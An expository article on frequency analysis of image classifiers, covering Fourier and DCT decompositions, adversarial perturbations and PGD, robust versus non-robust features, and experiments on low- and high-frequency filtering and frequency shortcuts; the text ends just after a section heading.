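# Frequency analysis of image features: which are predictive and which are sensitive to small perturbations

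## Image frequencies, predictive features and small perturbations

Frequency analysis describes a picture by how fine its patterns are instead of pixel by pixel. Gradual changes in brightness across the frame, such as from a bright sky to dark ground, are low frequencies, while fine details such as fur, leaf edges and film grain are high frequencies. Engineers have long used this split to compress pictures, as in JPEG, and since about 2018 machine learning researchers have used it to study what image classifiers respond to. A classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that learns from labelled examples to assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "frog" or "truck".

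An image classifier that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel a copy whose pixels someone has deliberately changed by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such a copy an adversarial example. In 2019 several groups proposed that models make these errors because they rely on patterns that do predict the label but that a tiny change can erase or reverse. Some of these groups located many of the patterns in the high frequencies. It is less clear whether a pattern is fragile because of its frequency or because of some other property that high frequencies tend to have.

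### Splitting an image into frequencies

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a weighted sum of waves. Each wave is a set of parallel light and dark stripes with a certain fineness and direction, and a frequency component is one such wave. The unit of fineness is cycles per image (cpi), the number of full waves that fit across the picture. *NFIG* (2025), a paper on generating images one frequency range at a time, gives the sum, which for an image H pixels high and W pixels wide comes to

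$$I(m,n) = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{u,v} F(u,v)\,(\cos\varphi + j\sin\varphi), \qquad \varphi = 2\pi\,(um/H + vn/W)$$

Here I(m,n) is the brightness of the pixel in row m and column n, j is the square root of minus one, and F(u,v) is the weight of the wave that repeats u times down the image and v times across it. F(u,v) is a complex number whose size gives the strength of the wave and whose angle gives the position of its stripes. The square of the size is the wave's power, and the power spectrum is a map of the power of all the waves. Researchers usually shift this map so that the lowest frequencies are at its centre. A cycle needs at least two pixels, so the finest wave along either side of a 32-pixel image has 16 cycles.

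The discrete cosine transform (DCT) does the same job with cosines alone, and hence with real numbers. *QEBA* (2020), a paper on attacking image classifiers, gives the formula, which for an N by N image X amounts to

$$X(m,n) = \sum_{k,l} c_k\, c_l\, Q(k,l)\, \cos\frac{(2m+1)k\pi}{2N}\, \cos\frac{(2n+1)l\pi}{2N}$$

where k and l run from 0 to N − 1 and Q holds the weights, or coefficients, with the lowest frequencies in its top-left corner. The constant c is √(1/N) for index 0 and √(2/N) for every other index. These constants look like bookkeeping, but they make the transform a pure change of axes: the squared coefficients add up to the same total as the squared pixel values. If someone alters an image by a total length of 0.5 in pixels, the coefficients also move by a total length of 0.5.

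Low-pass filtering an image means computing the weights of its waves, setting those of the fine waves to zero and transforming back, which leaves a blurred picture. High-pass filtering zeroes the coarse waves instead, and the two filtered pictures add up to the original. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, filtered each colour channel separately and dropped the imaginary part that the inverse transform can return, so that the network still received real-valued pixels. They worked mainly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The high-pass part of a photograph is faint, and Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, had to rescale their high-pass images to make them visible.

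### Why low frequencies hold most of the energy

High frequencies are faint because the power of natural images (photographs of ordinary scenes) falls off roughly as 1/f^α, where f is the frequency and α is typically near 2. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) averaged the power spectra of 12,000 patches of 128 by 128 pixels and found a slope close to −2 over more than a tenfold range of frequency. The exponent varies. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) gives a range of 0.8 to 1.5 for the exponent of the amplitude (the square root of the power), with a peak at 1.2, which corresponds to a power exponent of about 2.4. Still, *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) notes that people have found the same kind of scaling in very different image collections.

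Power in images falls at higher frequencies because neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar brightness, so most of the variation is gradual. The reason this fall follows a power law is less settled. *Spectral Analysis of Guanine and Cytosine Fluctuations of Mouse Genomic DNA*, which uses photographs as a comparison case for DNA sequences, describes two main theories. In one, the power law comes from the sharp edges between light and dark regions, and in the other, from the sizes of the uniform regions, which themselves follow a power law.

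With an exponent of 2, doubling the frequency cuts the power of each wave to a quarter. But the number of waves at a given frequency grows in proportion to the frequency, so every doubling holds the same total energy, with as much between 1 and 2 cpi as between 8 and 16. In an idealised image with waves from 1 to 16 cpi, leaving out its average brightness, half of the energy lies below 4 cpi, in only about a sixteenth of the waves. Individual low-frequency waves are therefore stronger, but the many weak high-frequency waves together hold substantial energy. *Beyond Compression* (2026), a study of how vision models represent frequency, allows for this by dividing the spectrum into 12 bands of logarithmically growing width, so that the upper bands still contain enough signal to measure.

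Yin and colleagues note that Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each pixel from a bell curve, spreads evenly over all frequencies. Noise that barely affects a strong low-frequency wave can therefore obscure a weak high-frequency one.

### Budgets, attacks and training against them

A perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original. Researchers measure its size with a norm and cap it with a perturbation budget, written ε. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. An attacker with an L-infinity budget can therefore change every pixel value by up to ε, whereas under an L2 budget each change uses up part of the allowance.

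A common L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 on pixel values between 0 and 1, or eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so a perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.7. L-infinity and L2 budgets also permit differently shaped changes, so a result under one norm may not hold under the other.

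With a budget fixed, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the model's loss the most. (The loss is the number that training tries to make small; it is high when the model gives the right label little weight.) The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

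$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))\right)$$

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, up or down, and α is the step size. If the step exceeds the budget, the operator Π moves the result back into the allowed set S around the original image x. The attacker repeats this until the loss stops rising. For an L2 budget, attackers usually replace the sign with the gradient, rescaled to a fixed length.

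PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. To check its reliability, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final loss values were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that other attacks that use only the gradient will not do much better. The conjecture is reasonable, but the error rate under PGD is still a lower bound on the error rate under the worst perturbation.

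The choice of attack step affects which frequencies a perturbation contains. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) points out that the sign function is nonlinear, so it turns some low-frequency content into high-frequency content. If an attacker restricts an L-infinity perturbation to a low-frequency band, some of it still ends up outside the band, while an L2 perturbation stays within it.

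Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. At every training step one perturbs the images so as to raise the loss, then adjusts the model to lower the loss on those perturbed images. Formally, the training procedure looks for the parameters θ that minimise the expected value of the worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

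In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training to produce a CIFAR-10 network that was still 46 per cent accurate under an iterative attack with full access to its parameters. As far as they knew, this was a record at the time.

Gaussian augmentation adds random noise to the training images. It takes less computation than adversarial training because it involves no search. Yin and colleagues drew a noise level for each batch, from zero up to a standard deviation of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs at higher resolution. Noise at the 0.1 level has an L2 length of about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, about three times the longest perturbation that the 8/255 budget allows. It does less harm than its length suggests because its direction is random. A model trained with neither method is called naturally trained.

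### Useful features and robustly useful ones

The idea of a pattern that predicts the label but breaks easily got its standard definition from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They treat the case of two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, and they shift and scale every feature so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data. Without the scaling, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

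$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

that is, if on average it points towards the correct label y by at least ρ. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still does so by at least γ after the worst perturbation in the allowed set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

A useful feature that fails this test for every γ is a useful, non-robust feature. The definition depends on the allowed set of perturbations, so a feature can be robust for one budget and non-robust for a larger one, or for another norm. Ordinary training rewards any feature that correlates with the label, whether or not it is robust. In one of several experiments supporting the theory, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that look wrongly labelled to people, and the networks still learned to classify normal images.

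For a linear feature, which multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, one can compute the effect of the attack exactly. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, does it in a few lines. If a is the list of weights, then f(x + δ) = f(x) + f(δ), so the best perturbation for a given label is the same for every image: push against a with the whole budget. The result is

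$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right] = \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \epsilon\, \frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of the unscaled feature over the data. The numerator is the norm of the weights a, using the norm dual to the attacker's. This is the L2 length of a for an L2 budget and the sum of the absolute weights for an L-infinity budget. The penalty depends on the budget and the scale of the feature, but not on how well the feature predicts.

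This example uses invented numbers. Suppose two classes differ in two DCT coefficients, each normally distributed around its class mean.

| | Coefficient A | Coefficient B |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | +3 and −3 | +0.3 and −0.3 |
| Spread within a class | 4 | 0.4 |
| Standard deviation over both classes | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 |
| Usefulness | 3/5 = 0.6 | 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 |
| Penalty for an L2 budget of 0.5 | 0.5/5 = 0.1 | 0.5/0.5 = 1 |
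| Usefulness after the attack | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The signs of A and B predict the label equally well, each giving the right class about 77 per cent of the time. An attack on A alone lowers this accuracy to 73 per cent. An attack on B alone lowers it to 31 per cent, well below chance, because the attacker has enough budget to flip the sign of a typical value. B is more fragile because it is the same signal as A at a tenth of the size. Frequency matters only through the power spectrum. High-frequency coefficients in photographs are usually the small ones, so B is more likely to be a fine wave than a coarse one. The accuracies would be the same if A were the fine wave and B the coarse one.

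Random noise would barely affect B. Although Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a length of 5.5, it changes any one coefficient by only about 0.1, and the accuracy of the guess falls from 77.3 to 76.7 per cent.

Goh looked at the trucks and frogs of CIFAR-10, using the main directions of variation in the data as linear features, and found that the high-frequency ones were both less robust and less useful. He found no single direction that was, like B, both strongly predictive and fragile. But many weak features can add up to one that is. Suppose that 100 independent coefficients have class means of ±0.03 and a spread of 0.4. Each has a usefulness of only about 0.07. Their sum, scaled to unit length, has class means of ±0.3 and a spread of 0.4, so it behaves exactly like B. Goh built useful, non-robust features from the CIFAR-10 data in much this way, by combining the directions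 below a threshold of robustness. High frequencies contain many weak waves, so they are a natural source of such combinations.

Ilyas and colleagues also prove a more general version for data in which each class has a Gaussian distribution. For a fixed total variance, an L2 attacker does the least damage to the best standard classifier when the variance is the same in every direction. Photographs are far from this condition if we treat their power spectrum as a rough list of variances by frequency. The comparison is rough because the theorem concerns variance within a class, and photographs are not Gaussian. They also show that adversarial training learns the correct class means but overestimates the variances, the smallest ones by the largest proportion. In the illustration, a standard classifier weights each coefficient by its mean divided by its variance, which gives B ten times the weight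 of A. With the variances given by their formula for adversarial training, and its free constant set to 1, B gets only about 1.2 times the weight of A. On this account, adversarial training reduces the relative weight of low-variance components, which in photographs are mostly the high frequencies.

The definition has a known flaw, which Goh found and Ilyas and colleagues accept. Adding a hundredth of coefficient A to a coefficient C that carries no label information and has a spread of only 0.01 gives a feature with a usefulness of 0.59, nearly all of A's. Yet an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can destroy that usefulness by moving C by fifty times its normal spread. The definition therefore classes the sum as a useful, non-robust feature, even though its useful part, A, is robust and only the useless part, C, is fragile. Ilyas and colleagues reply that their relabelling experiments rule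 this out as the explanation for real networks, because the networks would not have learned anything that transfers to normal images if their fragile features were of this kind.

Some adversarial examples do not exploit a feature of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for those that exploit a blind spot in one set of model weights. Ilyas and colleagues allowed for this possibility in 2019.

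### Four questions about a band

A band is a range of frequencies, such as the lowest quarter. Studies that describe a band as "important" or "vulnerable" may be answering any of four questions.

To test whether a frequency band contains information about the label, one filters the training images down to that band, trains a new classifier on them, and checks its accuracy on test images. High accuracy shows that the band contains such information. If accuracy is low, the information may still be there in a form that the network failed to learn.

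To test whether a model trained on full images uses the label information in a frequency band, researchers remove that band from the test images and measure the loss of accuracy. A model may not use a band that contains a lot of label information if another band was easier to learn from. Filtered images are also unlike anything in the training set, so some of the lost accuracy may come from their unfamiliarity.

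Yin and colleagues measure a model's sensitivity to different frequencies with a Fourier heat map. They add a single wave of fixed L2 norm to the test images, record the error rate, and repeat this for one frequency after another. Others use a band-limited attack, which searches for the worst perturbation within a frequency band. The two methods can disagree because a signal may withstand random noise but not a deliberately chosen perturbation, as coefficient B showed. A model may also be sensitive in a band that contains no label information if it never learned to ignore that band during training.

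To see how an unrestricted attack distributes its energy across frequencies, one can run PGD with no limit on frequency and take the transform of the perturbation it finds. The result depends on how the change is measured. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) measures the change in each DCT coefficient relative to the coefficient's own size, and on 200 CIFAR-10 images finds larger changes at high frequencies. But a change of 0.1 is 3 per cent of a coefficient of 3 and 33 per cent of a coefficient of 0.3. Since high-frequency coefficients are usually smaller in natural images, a perturbation with its energy spread evenly would also look like a high-frequency one on this measure. Yin and colleagues caution that such statistics always depend on how the attacker builds the perturbation.

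"Frequency" has two meanings in this literature that are easy to confuse. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) distinguishes image frequency, which is how fast brightness changes from pixel to pixel, from response frequency, which is how fast a network's output changes as its input changes. Papers on "spectral bias" often refer to response frequency.

### Where "low" ends and "high" begins

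Studies can differ on where they divide low frequencies from high. Wang and colleagues count as low everything within a radius r of the centre of the Fourier map, which is about 44 per cent of the components when r = 12 on a 32×32-pixel image. Yin and colleagues use a square of a chosen width, centred on the lowest frequency for a low-pass filter and on the highest for a high-pass one. To measure how much of an image corruption is high-frequency on CIFAR-10, they use a high-pass square 27 wide, which counts about 71 per cent of all components as high.

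Studies of frequency-restricted attacks mostly select frequencies by DCT index. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) keeps a top-left block of the coefficient table whose sides are a set fraction of the image's, and a fraction of one eighth leaves 1.6 per cent of the components. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) keeps a 128 by 128 block from images 299 pixels wide, or 18.3 per cent. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* numbers its bands from 0 to 63 and calls everything up to band 32 low-frequency. A perturbation that counts as low-frequency in one of these papers could count as high-frequency in another.

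DCT indices and positions on the Fourier map also use different units. Each step in DCT index adds half a cycle across the image, so index 16 means 8 cycles per image, while position 16 on the Fourier map means 16. The same number of cycles per image can also be a high or low frequency depending on image size. Sixteen cycles is the highest frequency that a CIFAR-10 image can represent along one side, but only a seventh of the 112-cycle limit for an ImageNet image at the common size of 224 pixels.

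## Classifiers trained and tested on filtered images

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, used Fourier filters to study why convolutional neural networks (CNNs) can do well on test images and still fail on adversarial examples. They suspected that training and test photographs share superficial statistics, so a network can score well by learning those statistics without learning what the objects look like.

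They made two filtered versions of CIFAR-10 in which people can still recognise the objects. The low-pass version keeps the components within a radius of 11 on the Fourier map, about 37 per cent of the total. The other deletes each component with a probability of 10 per cent, using the same random mask for every image. They trained a 200-layer network on each version and tested it on all of them. The table gives the error rates in per cent.

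| Trained on | Tested on whole images | Tested on low-pass images | Tested on randomly filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 5.22 | 23.37 | 11.26 |
| Low-pass images | 6.35 | 7.07 | 17.09 |
| Randomly filtered images | 6.47 | 34.19 | 5.90 |
| All three | 5.37 | 7.25 | 6.30 |

A network trained on whole images makes more than four times as many errors when the fine waves are removed, so it relies on them. But a network trained without those waves has an error rate only about one percentage point higher on whole images. The fine waves therefore add very little information about the label beyond what the coarser waves provide.

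Part of the first network's loss of accuracy probably comes from unfamiliarity with filtered images. Deleting a random tenth of the components doubles its error rate, although this removes far less of the image than low-pass filtering does. Extra depth hardly helped. On low-pass images, a 92-layer network had an error rate of 25.75 per cent, against 23.37 per cent for the 200-layer one. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, Jo and Bengio kept only about 6 per cent of the components by cutting at a radius of 4.25, and the deeper network's error rate rose from 1.9 to 8.3 per cent. Training on all three versions of the images closed most of the gap on both datasets. Jo and Bengio doubted that this taught the network anything about objects, and compared it to adversarial training, which does not protect a network against adversarial examples in general.

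### Images classified by their faint part

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer CNN, on whole CIFAR-10 images and then split test images into low- and high-frequency parts at r = 12. For eight of these images, the network labelled the whole image and its high-frequency part correctly but the low-frequency part incorrectly. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost the same as the original, and the high-frequency part is barely visible. Because the eight images were hand-picked, they don't show how often this happens.

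To check whether the network was responding to noise, they split images with another common denoising method, singular value decomposition, which represents an image as a sum of simple patterns and drops the weakest. Far fewer images then behaved like the eight. They concluded that the network uses something more specific than random noise.

Wang and colleagues also tried the split on object detection, where a network has to find and name every object in a picture. They ran a standard detector on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and split the images at r = 128. The detector's mean average precision, a score lowered by both missed and wrongly reported objects, was 35.6 per cent on whole images, 27.5 on the low-frequency parts and 10.7 on the high-frequency parts. Some loss on the low-frequency parts is unsurprising because they are blurred, which hides small objects. But in 1,684 images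 the detector recognised some objects better after the blurring, and they could find no apparent reason for it.

### Training on one part of the spectrum

Wang and colleagues also tested which frequencies a network learns first by measuring its accuracy on low-pass copies of the CIFAR-10 training images throughout training. After one pass through the data, the network correctly classified about 40 per cent of the r = 4 copies, which are very blurry. When they shuffled the labels at random, so that the network could only memorise them, training took 300 passes instead of 100 and the network learned almost nothing that helped it classify the r = 4 copies.

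They conjectured that networks learn low frequencies first because their relationship to the label holds across more images, so using it lowers the loss fastest. To test this, they trained new networks on only the low-frequency or only the high-frequency part of each image and tested them on whole images. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Radius r | Low part: training | Low part: whole test images | High part: training | High part: whole test images |
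|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.7 | 61.7 | 98.9 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 97.9 | 71.5 | 97.7 | 9.2 |
| 12 | 97.9 | 75.2 | 98.0 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 98.4 | 77.1 | 93.8 | 12.8 |

From r = 8 upwards, the networks trained on high frequencies did about as well as guessing, which gives 10 per cent accuracy with ten classes. Their high training accuracy means little because a network can memorise its training images, as the experiment with shuffled labels showed. These results do not establish that high frequencies hold almost no label information that carries over to new images, though they may suggest it.

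An experiment by Yin and colleagues contradicts this. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN, on severely filtered ImageNet images and tested it on images filtered in the same way. The network was more than 50 per cent accurate on images with only high frequencies, which look blank to a person, and more than 30 per cent accurate on images with only low frequencies, which look like globs of colour. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so guessing would be 0.1 per cent accurate.

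The two results are compatible because Yin and colleagues tested on filtered images and Wang and colleagues tested on whole ones. The first experiment measures whether a band contains label information that a network can learn, and the second measures whether a rule learned from one band still works on the whole image. A network trained only on fine waves was never trained to ignore coarse ones, which make up most of the energy of a whole photograph. Its 10 per cent accuracy may mean that the unfamiliar coarse waves disrupted a rule that would have worked without them. A network trained on coarse waves has an easier test, because the whole image adds only faint fine waves. The table is therefore weak evidence for the conjecture about which association generalises better. Testing each network on images filtered like its training set would have been fairer.

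The low-frequency results in the table also depend on the training recipe. At a radius of 12, Wang and colleagues measured 75.2 per cent on whole images, about ten points below the 85.6 per cent of their ordinary network. At a radius of 11, Jo and Bengio measured 93.65 per cent, about one point below their ordinary network. The two experiments share a dataset and design and have nearly equal cut-offs, but Jo and Bengio used a much deeper network, a different optimiser and randomly flipped and cropped training images. Any estimate of how much the high frequencies add to accuracy on CIFAR-10 should therefore be reported with the training recipe.

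Yin and colleagues also trained networks behind a permanent, milder filter, and tested them through the same filter. The accuracies on clean images show an asymmetry:

| | No filter | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: components kept | 100% | 22% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 96.3% | 92.4% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet: components kept | 100% | 4% | 99% |
| ImageNet: accuracy | 76.2% | 70.8% | 75.0% |

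On ImageNet, removing the finest 96 per cent of frequency components lowers accuracy by about five percentage points. On CIFAR-10, removing the coarsest 6 per cent lowers accuracy more than half as much as removing the finest 78 per cent. Low-frequency components therefore matter more, on average, than high-frequency ones. Yin and colleagues also report that, under severe filtering, accuracy falls much faster as they remove low frequencies than as they remove high ones. The high frequencies of a photograph are useful mainly in large numbers, and much of their information is redundant.

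*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) trains a ResNet-18 on STL-10, a ten-class set of photographs, and replaces the unwanted frequency band in each image with the same band from another, randomly chosen training image. This partly avoids the unfamiliarity problem, because the network sees every frequency in training although only one band is related to the label. The network fits its training images well with either band, but does poorly on new photographs when it has had to rely on high frequencies. This suggests that, at least on this dataset, high frequencies alone predict the label less well than low ones, and it is better evidence for this than a test on whole images. The comparison still favours the low band, because a network relying on high frequencies must learn to ignore strong low frequencies from the wrong image, which is harder than ignoring faint high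 ones.

Networks use the fine waves even though they are faint, and Wang and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation is partly responsible. It rescales the signals inside a network for each batch of training images, which could lift weak signals to the level of strong ones. When they trained on low-frequency images only, batch normalisation did not always improve accuracy, and it helped less as the radius shrank. That fits their explanation, although any technique may help less when there is less to learn. Mix-up, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, gave similar test accuracy but made the network use more of the high frequencies. The waves beyond r = 12 had almost no effect on an adversarially trained network.

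### Does using high frequencies cost robustness?

From the eight images Wang and colleagues derive a formal trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They assume that people classify an image by its low-frequency part alone, so the low-pass version x_l of an image x has the same correct label as x. They also assume that for some image the model gives different answers to x and x_l. Their corollary states that the model cannot be both accurate and robust on that image, for any way of measuring distance d and any budget with

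$$\epsilon > d(x, x_l)$$

The proof has two cases. If the model labels x wrongly, it is not accurate on x. If it labels x correctly, it must label x_l wrongly, and because x_l is a permitted perturbation of x, the model is not robust.

The argument is valid, but how much it explains depends on how far x_l is from x. Wang and colleagues don't report this distance, but one can estimate it from the idealised image of the previous section, in which every doubling of frequency between 1 and 16 cpi holds the same energy. In that image, the range from 12 to 16 cpi holds about 10 per cent of the energy. Assuming that pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of 0.2, the variation around the mean in a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of 0.2 × √3072, or about 11. The high-frequency part has a length of √0.10 times that, roughly 3.6. With the steeper power exponent of 2.4, it is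 about 2.7.

A perturbation within the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 has an L2 length of at most about 1.7, so it cannot reach a low-pass copy at a distance of 2.7 or more. An L2 budget of 0.5 is smaller still. The corollary therefore does not apply to ordinary photographs at the budgets researchers normally use, though it could apply to images with very little contrast or detail. A larger radius brings x_l closer to x, but it also makes the model less likely to change its answer, so the second assumption becomes harder to meet.

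PGD with a small budget of 0.03, close to 8/255, cut the naturally trained network's accuracy from 85.6 to 0.3 per cent. The corollary does not explain this, because it concerns one large change, the deletion of a whole frequency band. To connect the two, one would have to show that PGD's small changes work by altering the same high-frequency patterns.

Wang and colleagues tried to show something close to this by making a network less sensitive to high frequencies. Sliding a kernel over an image multiplies each frequency component of the image by the kernel's component at that frequency. A smooth kernel, whose neighbouring weights are similar, has small high-frequency components, so it mostly removes high frequencies from the image. This reasoning applies directly only to the first layer, because later layers do not take the image as input. Wang and colleagues plotted the first-layer kernels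 of a naturally trained and an adversarially trained network, and the adversarially trained network's kernels looked smoother.

They then smoothed the kernels of trained networks by hand, with no further training. They added ρ times the sum of each weight's eight neighbours to that weight. The table shows percentage accuracy without an attack and under PGD at two L-infinity budgets.

| Network | No attack | PGD, 0.03 | PGD, 0.09 |
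|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training | 85.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Natural training, smoothed with ρ = 0.25 | 74.3 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Natural training, smoothed with ρ = 1 | 63.1 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| Adversarial training | 70.7 | 40.3 | 3.8 |
| Adversarial training, smoothed with ρ = 1 | 63.8 | 33.7 | 13.1 |

At a perturbation budget of 0.03, smoothing raises accuracy under attack from 0.3 to 8.6 per cent but lowers accuracy on clean images by 22.5 points. Always giving the same answer would score 10 per cent on ten equally common classes, regardless of the attack. Adversarial training reaches 40.3 per cent at the same budget and keeps more of the clean accuracy. Smoothing the adversarially trained network lowers its accuracy at this budget.

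At a budget of 0.09, the smoothed natural network is 7.8 per cent accurate and the adversarially trained one 3.8 per cent, which Wang and colleagues count in favour of their method. I would not put much weight on this difference, because both figures are below chance and the smoothed network has the same accuracy at a budget of 0.06. A working attack normally lowers accuracy more with a larger budget, so PGD may have had trouble searching the smoothed network. An attack that adapts to the smoothing might lower its accuracy further.

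They conclude that adversarially robust networks tend to have smooth kernels, but that smooth kernels do not make a network robust. Removing high-frequency sensitivity from the first layer therefore leaves most of the vulnerability in place.

### When the coarse waves are the problem

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mostly contain objects with recognisable shapes. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied images in which shape matters little, such as tissue under a microscope, fabrics and ground surfaces. They applied the DCT to each whole image, grouped the coefficients by diagonal from coarse to fine, and trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch for each number of deleted diagonals. They filtered the training and test images in the same way, as Yin and colleagues had done.

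Deleting fine waves made little difference on these datasets, while deleting a few coarse ones raised accuracy by up to 10 per cent. Accuracy on tissue images rose from 84 to 88 per cent. On ground surfaces, deleting only the first diagonal raised accuracy from 69.0 to 76.0 per cent, averaged over six training settings. That diagonal holds one coefficient for each colour channel, the channel's average brightness. On CIFAR-10 the best gain was 0.6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

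Şirin and colleagues call this a low-frequency shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has little to do with what defines the class. In their account, the shortcuts are shading and camera effects, which are few and easy to learn, so the network relies on them and neglects the many fine details that would work better. Some of the gain may instead come from deleting the average brightness, which evens out differences in exposure and can make training easier whether or not the network was using a shortcut. The gain did persist across two optimisers and twelve training settings on the ground-surface images.

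The networks that relied on coarse waves were also fragile. Artificial fog, which mostly alters low frequencies, cut their accuracy by as much as 70 per cent, and deleting coarse waves from the training and test images recovered up to 40 per cent. Fog is not a worst-case perturbation of limited size, so the coarse patterns that predict the label in these datasets but fail under fog may still be robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

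Removing low frequencies did not always help. On the fabric images, it lowered the accuracy of vision transformers, which split an image into patches and compare them. It also sharply lowered the accuracy of CLIP, a large model trained on pairs of images and captions.

Classifiers for closely related classes also seem to rely more on high frequencies than on low ones, unlike classifiers for everyday photographs. *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026) compares low-pass and high-pass versions of such a dataset at 518 by 518 pixels, again with a ResNet-18. Slight blurring raises accuracy a little, probably by removing noise, but strong blurring makes it collapse, while high-pass filtering lowers it only gradually.

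### Frequency shortcuts in single classes

A network can also use different waves for different classes. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, first showed this with artificial images. They made four datasets of four classes each, in which one class contained waves from only a quarter of the spectrum, ranging from the lowest quarter in the first dataset to the highest in the last. A ResNet-18 learned that class first in all four. An early preference for coarse waves, like the one on CIFAR-10, therefore depends on which waves separate the classes most easily and is not built into the network.

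They then took ten classes from ImageNet. For each class they deleted one frequency at a time from its images, recorded how much the loss rose, and kept the 5 per cent of frequencies whose removal raised it most. They filtered all the test images to keep only those frequencies. If the network still classifies images of that class correctly, and also assigns many images of other classes to it, those frequencies are a shortcut for that class.

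Zebras are the clearest case. Using 5 per cent of the frequencies, the network recognised 80 per cent of the zebras, but it also labelled 12 per cent of the other images "zebra", compared with 0.2 per cent when the images were unfiltered. For container ships, the figures were 54 and 19 per cent. The network recognised no wagons. It also labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra with high confidence. Training on images with altered textures removed the zebra shortcut but created one for Siamese cats. The network then recognised 98 per cent of the Siamese cats but gave the same label to 55 per cent of the other images.

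To see how shortcuts affect performance on new data, Shunxin Wang and colleagues built a test set of related classes in styles such as paintings, sketches and toys, with horses in place of zebras. The network labelled only 3 per cent of the horses as zebras, which counted as the correct answer, while its average accuracy over all ten classes was 37 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute the low score to the network's reliance on stripes. The test is harsh, though, because a horse is not a zebra and the network had no class for horses.

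Deleting frequencies one at a time is slow and misses groups that matter only together. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, estimated that this method would take 8,500 hours on the full ImageNet. They instead tested random groups of frequencies, kept the best and searched within those, which took 220 hours. They found shortcuts in both CNNs and transformers. The most extreme class was "window screen", which a ResNet-18 recognised 66 per cent of the time from whole images and 94 per cent from about 5 per cent of the frequencies.

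Most of these shortcuts correspond to textures. Classifiers did better on classes with shortcuts than on other classes when tested on ordinary images and on images with noise, blur or weather effects. They did worse on classes with shortcuts when tested on cartoons, paintings and other renditions, which do not preserve the texture.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio also attacked the models with FGSM, a one-step relative of PGD, at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Classes with shortcuts, especially strong shortcuts, stayed more accurate than the others. They conclude that the shortcut patterns resist adversarial noise because such small changes hardly alter a texture. The evidence is limited because these classes were also easier to classify without an attack, and a one-step attack is weak. But if small perturbations mainly destroyed the patterns that networks find easiest to use, these classes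 should have been affected most.

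## Sensitivity maps and the shift to low frequencies

Researchers can test a network's sensitivity by adding a wave to an image, instead of filtering waves out, and checking whether the network still gives the right answer. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) ran this test one wave at a time in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*. Yin and colleagues, who describe that paper as concurrent work, used the same idea to compare training methods. Their comparison is the main evidence that training against noise or attacks makes a model rely more on low frequencies.

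### Adding one wave at a time

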